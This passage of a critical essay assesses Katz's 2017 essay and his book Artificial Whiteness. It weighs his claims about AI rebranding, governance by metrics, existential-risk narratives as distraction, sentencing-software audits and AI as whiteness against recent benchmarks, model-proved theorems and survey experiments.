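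Models do much worse when the answer depends on what a scene implies. In *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), the AI company Elorian presents a benchmark of 522 questions about images and short videos, which it built with Scale AI. People scored 93.1% and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. The gap was wider on questions about other people's minds, at 89.1% against 46.1%. One question asks whether the people around an aircraft are visitors or crew. The aircraft's open access panels show they are crew, but three leading models answered "visitors" on every attempt. Katz complained in 2017 that the motives and intentions of the people in his photographs were "entirely lost". Models now recover a good deal of this, but much less than people do.

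His broader claim, that these systems were in no danger of approaching human thought, is no longer accurate as a description of AI. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse*, a post on his blog *Shtetl-Optimized*, that OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October 2026. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are very hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, complains in messages he quotes that the paper is almost unreadable, but says that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". The following month, as Aaronson recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a generalised form of the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem from 1859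 about the zeros of certain functions. The proof comes with 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

It is hard to describe this as only matching patterns to profitable data. Katz could reasonably reply that mathematics is the sort of analytic problem-solving that AI researchers have always mistaken for the whole of intelligence. But he would then be objecting to what researchers count as intelligence, whereas he had previously argued that their machines did not have much of it.

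### Whose description is correct

That complaint comes from Alison Adam, whose book *Artificial Knowing* examines gender in AI research. She uses the phrase "view from nowhere" for treating intelligence as independent of who is thinking and in what circumstances. One of her examples is Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on a general theory of human cognition. Adam worked out from the records that their experimental subjects were all male undergraduates at the university where the two men taught. Newell and Simon worked in symbolic AI, so the criticism applies to programs unrelated to behaviourism or neural networks. Katz later called this view an "epistemic forgery" in his book.

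Katz finds the same attitude in the way Google evaluated Show and Tell. Two workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated the program's caption for each image from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (no errors). They typically agreed 65% of the time, and the researchers averaged their scores when they didn't. Katz says this would blur differences of context. It might, but people in the same social position can also disagree over whether an error is "minor". The researchers report nothing about who the workers were, so the 65% figure cannot show why they disagreed. The averaging also had no effect on what the program learned, since it was used only in the evaluation.

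The training data support his argument better. Vinyals and colleagues describe most of their captions, which paid labellers wrote, as "relatively visual and unbiased". They considered captions that people had written for their own Flickr photographs noisier, because these might not be visual or unbiased. This was sensible for their purposes, but the owner of a photograph often knows who is in it and what was going on, and the researchers treated the effects of that knowledge as noise.

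Katz suggests that a viewer in Ramallah may see a checkpoint differently from a viewer in London. His example does not show this, because both viewers would reject the caption's snow-covered slope. The difference appears when captions are accurate. "A soldier carries out a security check" and "a man under occupation has to prove he is unarmed" could both describe the photograph, and a better camera or a larger network would not settle which to use. By contrast, the proof checker Lean can verify a mathematical proof regardless of who wrote it or reads it.

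Better models therefore solve only part of the problem. They can get rid of the snow and learn how people in different places would describe the scene. A higher benchmark score helps less, because someone has to write the benchmark's answers. Elorian grades responses against human-written rubrics, which works well for the aircraft crew but would be contentious for the checkpoint. *Institutional Books* (2026), a project that captions pictures from digitised books, calls judging captions of historical images "inherently subjective".

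None of this shows that machines are far from human thought, since a human viewer in London also sees the checkpoint from a particular perspective. Adam's criticism is about authority, and it becomes more pressing as models improve, because people are more likely to accept a fluent and accurate description as neutral. Users can ask a current model for several descriptions of the same photograph, which they couldn't do with Show and Tell, but if they don't ask, they get the one its developers trained it to give.

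## The political uses of the label, and how the essay became a book

Katz's worry about whose description counts is also political, because powerful people gain when others take a machine's output for neutral fact. He claims that promoting AI spreads rule by metrics, that talk of superhuman machines drew attention away from surveillance, and that correcting bias in court software can obscure the prison system around it.

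### Governance by the numbers

Katz's main example of how AI spreads Supiot's "governance by the numbers" is science, where a learning system would need some measure of good work to maximise. Google already collected citation counts through Google Scholar and did not let outsiders download them in bulk. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg co-founded, had bought a start-up whose software analysed such metrics to help scientists choose among millions of papers. *MIT Technology Review* took Google's output of more than two hundred papers in 2016 as a sign that the company had entered "the scientific stratosphere".

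Katz concedes that the effort to value research in economic terms is long-running, so he has to show that AI made it worse. A magazine's count of a company's papers doesn't show this, because counting papers is an old practice that doesn't depend on AI.

The reasoning also has a gap, because the number that a program maximises in training need not be one that anybody uses to rank people. Google maximised a number when it trained Show and Tell, but nobody used that number to rank photographers. The argument works much better for programs that judge people or their work, such as software that recommends papers by their citations. A milder version also seems right. Learning systems do best where success is easy to score, which gives their promoters a reason to favour those parts of a field. Lean, for example, can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem was worth proving.

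Katz also accuses writers on AI of using it to promote ordinary market policies. In *Humans Need Not Apply*, Jerry Kaplan expects AI to destroy jobs but says that growth will eliminate inequality without taking from the wealthy. His remedies include corporate tax cuts that depend on a new "objective" metric. The proposal fits Katz's argument well because it combines such a metric with a market policy. But people who expect the same job losses have also called for a basic income or heavier taxes on capital, so the forecast does not lead to only one policy. In *Artificial Whiteness*, Katz adds the example of the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who warned in 1986 against taxing automation too heavily. This suggests that the practice is old and owes little to the rebranding of the 2010s.

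Katz is less convincing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He lists Bostrom's remark that education is "probably subject to diminishing returns" among the clichés about competing in markets. But by Katz's own account, Bostrom was discussing how to reach superintelligence, meaning intellect far beyond any human's, so the remark expresses doubt that schools could produce it rather than a view on education policy.

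### Surveillance and superintelligence

In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked files showing that the US National Security Agency (NSA) ran mass surveillance with help from technology companies. The term "big data" then began to sound sinister. Katz argues that excitement about AI, with its "confusion about wild futures", later diverted attention from surveillance.

The wild futures Katz has in mind are mostly hopeful. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Life 3.0*, imagines robots doing the work that slaves did in ancient Athens. He also imagines superhuman civilisations that absorb their neighbours by persuasion, "leaving the assimilated better off", which Katz thinks echoes colonialism. In a footnote, Katz discusses a 2017 conference on "Beneficial AI", held by the Future of Life Institute, which he says Elon Musk largely funded. Many participants were AI entrepreneurs. Tegmark, a co-organiser, says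 the organisers "banned" journalists because of how the press had covered Musk's remarks on AI at MIT. Katz uses the conference to complain about who gets to plan for AI's effects. It does not seem to have been meant to distract the public, since reporters were kept out.

The dates fit the diversion claim only loosely, because mentions of AI had been rising for several years before Snowden's leaks. In the book, Katz illustrates the claim with one article, a January 2014 *New York Times* report on Google's purchase of DeepMind. The report discusses Google's hold on search without connecting it to surveillance, and ends with a DeepMind founder saying that a superintelligent machine could get rid of humanity quite efficiently.

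Katz also writes that distrust of the platforms grew over the next few years, especially after the 2016 US election. If so, the diversion did not work for long, and in the book he calls it temporary. He counted mentions of "artificial intelligence" and "big data" but not of "surveillance" or "NSA". Counting those too might have shown whether coverage of surveillance fell as coverage of AI rose.

It has since become common to make the narrower claim that warnings of human extinction distract from the harm AI does now. One interviewee in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) said that Tegmark's and Bostrom's books contain "wonderful stories" that are easy to talk about, though the greatest risk may lie elsewhere. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

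Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines with short lead texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They still thought these harms were more likely than extinction.

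One result in the second experiment suggested distraction. People who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The third experiment, with 4,800 Americans, found no such drop, but it was not an exact repeat because half the people in the second experiment were British.

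The study is good evidence against the idea that alarming headlines displace people's other worries. It is less informative about Katz's version, which concerns the subjects that newspapers and politicians take up. A questionnaire that asks directly about present harms reminds respondents of them, and people can go on caring about surveillance while hearing much less about it.

Talk of extinction may not even be a very effective distraction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that stories about extinction have failed to mobilise the public. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more.

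People who take the risk of catastrophe seriously reply that one worry about AI tends to reinforce another, as in the LessWrong forum post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*. The first experiment by Hoes and Gilardi slightly supports this, since the extinction headlines also made people think AI more capable of causing present harms, though the effect was weaker in the third experiment. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) gives the editors of *Nature* a different reply, that a sufficiently terrible outcome deserves attention even if it is unlikely.

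A warning about superintelligence can suit a company and still be correct. Katz could dismiss superintelligence in 2017 because he thought AI systems were nowhere near human thought. Now that they have proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, he would have to answer the warnings on their merits.

The diversion claim may be stronger when applied to investors and regulators. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promises of AI matching every human intellectual ability are too far in the future for anyone to check, but keep attracting money and attention in the meantime. He thinks talk of existential risk helps investors present extreme risk-taking as an ethical duty. The experiments on the public do not bear on this argument, but he bases it on statements by industry leaders, which do not show whether regulators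 would have acted differently without such talk.

### Sentencing and algorithmic accountability

Courts in several US states use software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and judges consider the score when sentencing. By 2017, analysts had found that some of this software systematically gave Black defendants higher scores. Supporters of algorithmic accountability want to examine such systems and correct the bias, but Katz warns that this can be "a sleight of hand".

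Katz draws on the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who argued in 2011 that discussing prisons in terms of "at risk" populations leads people to overlook the institutions involved. Policies on immigration, housing and child welfare can combine to leave a group "overpoliced and underprotected" long before any member faces a judge. Katz says that looking for at-risk groups inside a computer system also leads people to overlook the institutions involved.

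Suppose two people have committed the same minor offence, but only the one who lives on a heavily patrolled street has an arrest record. Even a program that processes the records without error will score that person as the greater risk. Its makers could adjust the scores to remove the racial gap, but the patrols, the prisons and the company's contract would remain.

Katz adds that the supposed opacity of deep networks is "a gift to systems of power", because it leaves nobody to hold accountable. This argument fits the courts less well than he implies. The risk scores of the time were generally fairly simple statistical formulas, and when defendants could not inspect one, it was usually because the vendor kept it secret. But calling such a formula "AI" is a good example of the renaming he complains about.

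The case for auditing is still strong. Katz knows about the racial gap only because somebody examined the scores. A defendant due for sentencing next month can use that finding but cannot wait for mass incarceration to end. An audit can also supply the best argument for scrapping a tool. Katz does not ask whether the scores are more or less biased than judges working without them. In his interview with DigiLabour, he objects to that question because it takes the prison system for granted, but the defendant has good reason to want an answer. Crenshaw's argument shows that an unbiased score would not make the system just, but that is no reason to tolerate a biased one in the meantime.

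Katz ends with Arendt's "thoughtlessness", asking what governance by the numbers and the language of bias are "if not ways to limit thought by piling metrics upon metrics", which is more a lament than a further argument. But he also takes from Arendt the practical point that whether to pursue such projects is a political question for the many to settle, with no technocratic answer.

### What the book kept and changed

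*Artificial Whiteness* came out in November 2020. Three of its chapters reuse much of the essay, in places almost word for word.

| Essay (2017) | Book (2020) |
|---|---|
| Word counts to 2016, a graph of NIPS papers and a table of hired academics | Chapter 2 extends the media counts to 2018 and leaves out the graph and the table; a note on the new laboratories cites the essay |
| A paragraph on Snowden | Chapter 2 gives Snowden a section, placed before governance by the numbers |
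| Games and photographs as signs of a narrow idea of intelligence | Chapter 3 uses the same examples to illustrate "epistemic forgeries" |
| Sentencing software | Chapter 4 turns to policing, deportation and institutes that study AI ethics |
| No equivalent | Chapter 5 presents AI as a "technology of whiteness" |

In 2017 Katz wrote that mentions of AI "surged" in the late 2000s and rose most sharply in 2013. Describing a new version of the chart in the book, Katz writes that it was "only around 2013 that usage rose sharply again". Both descriptions can be true of the same curve, but the later one dates the start of the renewed rise to around 2013, the year of Snowden's leaks.

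"Expert industry" is an improvement on the essay's "campaign". Katz uses the phrase for academics, journalists and policy specialists who adapt their work to whatever label is in fashion, without needing a corporate plan to do so. But he then stretches the charge from university AI centres and their donors to Harvard's farmland in Brazil, by one estimate 300,000 hectares, where local people accuse the farms of poisoning their water and crops. The connection with AI is that the same institutions are involved, but Harvard could have bought the land whatever anyone called its computing research.

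In chapter 3, Katz uses "epistemic forgery" to mean a fiction about knowledge or thought that gives AI its authority. He describes three: that intelligence is universal, that machines match or surpass human thought, and that a computation reaches the truth by itself once experts have started it. He compares the third to the economist Friedrich Hayek's picture of the market, which draws on more knowledge than any person has and which nobody controls. Skinner similarly claimed that behavioural scientists control environments, not people. In both cases, somebody sets the conditions and then disclaims the result. This explains how people escape responsibility more precisely than the essay's remark about opacity does, and it has aged much better than the claim that machines surpassing human thought is a fiction.

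Katz's tone hardens most in chapter 4. He had earlier written that algorithmic accountability "can" hide institutions, but here he accuses two institutes, AI Now and Data & Society, of "carceral-positive logic", by which he means using progressive language to justify and expand policing and prisons. His main example is a 2019 AI Now report on predictive policing, the police use of data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. The report concluded that systems trained on data from departments with a record of misconduct "cannot be relied on" without extensive auditing or similar safeguards. Katz objects that the report treats bad policing as a deviation from good policing, and that audits would put more money into police computing.

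Katz prefers the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a Los Angeles group with many organisers from heavily policed neighbourhoods, which wants to dismantle predictive policing rather than oversee it. Yet the coalition's report explains the main equation behind PredPol, a predictive policing system. Activists can evidently study a system's technical details closely and still reject the whole system, which weakens his contrast between activists and the experts who "peer inward into the computing box".

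He makes a similar complaint about *Gender Shades*, a study by Joy Buolamwini and colleagues that compared how accurately commercial programs labelled faces of different skin tones as male or female. He thinks it gave companies a measure they could use to improve surveillance. The warning is fair, but inaccurate facial recognition is also dangerous, because police may arrest the wrong person. Katz told DigiLabour that activists had demanded bans on the technology while experts were still calling for it to be fixed, and that the experts then had to change their position. He treats this as another adaptation under pressure, and it is hard to tell what a researcher at one of these institutes would have to do to satisfy him.

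### The whiteness thesis

The essay discusses race in connection with the photographs, Adam's criticism and sentencing. It does not contain the book's central argument that AI serves white supremacy by advancing imperial and capitalist projects, and that it also resembles whiteness as an ideology. Katz does not mean that all AI researchers are personally racist, or merely that too few of them are Black.

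Katz compares AI to whiteness because both are vague, changeable and useful to those in power. He writes that the United States refused citizenship to Japanese applicants because they were not "Caucasian", and to Indian applicants, whom anthropologists did class as Caucasian, because they were not "white". The definition changed, but it was still used to exclude people. He says that AI likewise meant symbolic rules in one decade and neural networks in another, while its promoters kept offering it to the military and business. On this view, the recent interest in AI ethics is the latest such change.

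The claim about service rests on evidence that readers can check, such as military funding and the use of software in policing. The claim about resemblance is weaker. "National security" and "innovation" are, like AI, vague terms that suit powerful institutions, so Katz needs something that ties AI to whiteness in particular. He points to the talk of slaves and colonies, and to a 1972 diagram by Newell and Simon that lists "U.S.", "French" and "Chinese" cultures from top to bottom. He reads the list as a ranking. The diagram's evolutionary scale, with "Man" at the top, gives that reading some support, but the order of the cultures may not be a ranking, since any vertical list has to put something first.

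Katz also describes AI researchers' anger at critics such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus as a form of "white fragility", the defensiveness of white people when someone challenges their racial position. He acknowledges that these critics were not talking about whiteness. Researchers in most fields would resent being told that their subject is incoherent.

The rebranding claim does not depend on Katz's comparison of AI to whiteness, so a reader can reject chapter 5 and still accept most of chapter 2. Companies could rename data analysis to attract staff and investors even in a society without racism, and counts of the phrase "artificial intelligence" cannot show whether AI resembles whiteness. The comparison does depend on the rebranding claim, because Katz uses the rebranding as his most recent example of AI changing shape.

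The thesis does change what Katz wants done. The essay ends by calling for a collective political decision, but by the time of the book he wanted people to reject AI altogether. He told Sirvent (2020), in *BAR Book Forum*, that he hoped activists would "see the value in refusing AI and the institutional networks that sustain it".

Two reviewers in library and information journals liked the book. Gregory Laynor, in *Information & Culture*, admitted that Katz's turn to writers such as Toni Morrison and W. E. B. Du Bois "might seem outlandish" but called the book a "much-needed challenge to the mystique of the AI label". He was troubled that correcting bias in facial recognition might make policing worse, and he singled out the pages on the Los Angeles coalition for praise. He repeated the account of Snowden and the rebranding without questioning the evidence for it.

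Jasmine Clark, in *College & Research Libraries*, was most struck by the role of universities and by scholars whose concern for ethics is "performative". Writing as a Black woman who works in digital scholarship, she recognised many of the problems Katz describes and said that they extend well beyond AI. Her account supports his criticism of universities, but it also suggests that much of that criticism is not specific to AI.

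The book has been translated into Japanese and Portuguese. Katz later joined the Digital Studies faculty at the University of Michigan and wrote an article for *Monthly Review* on intelligence under a "racial capitalist regime", a subject much closer to the book than to the essay.
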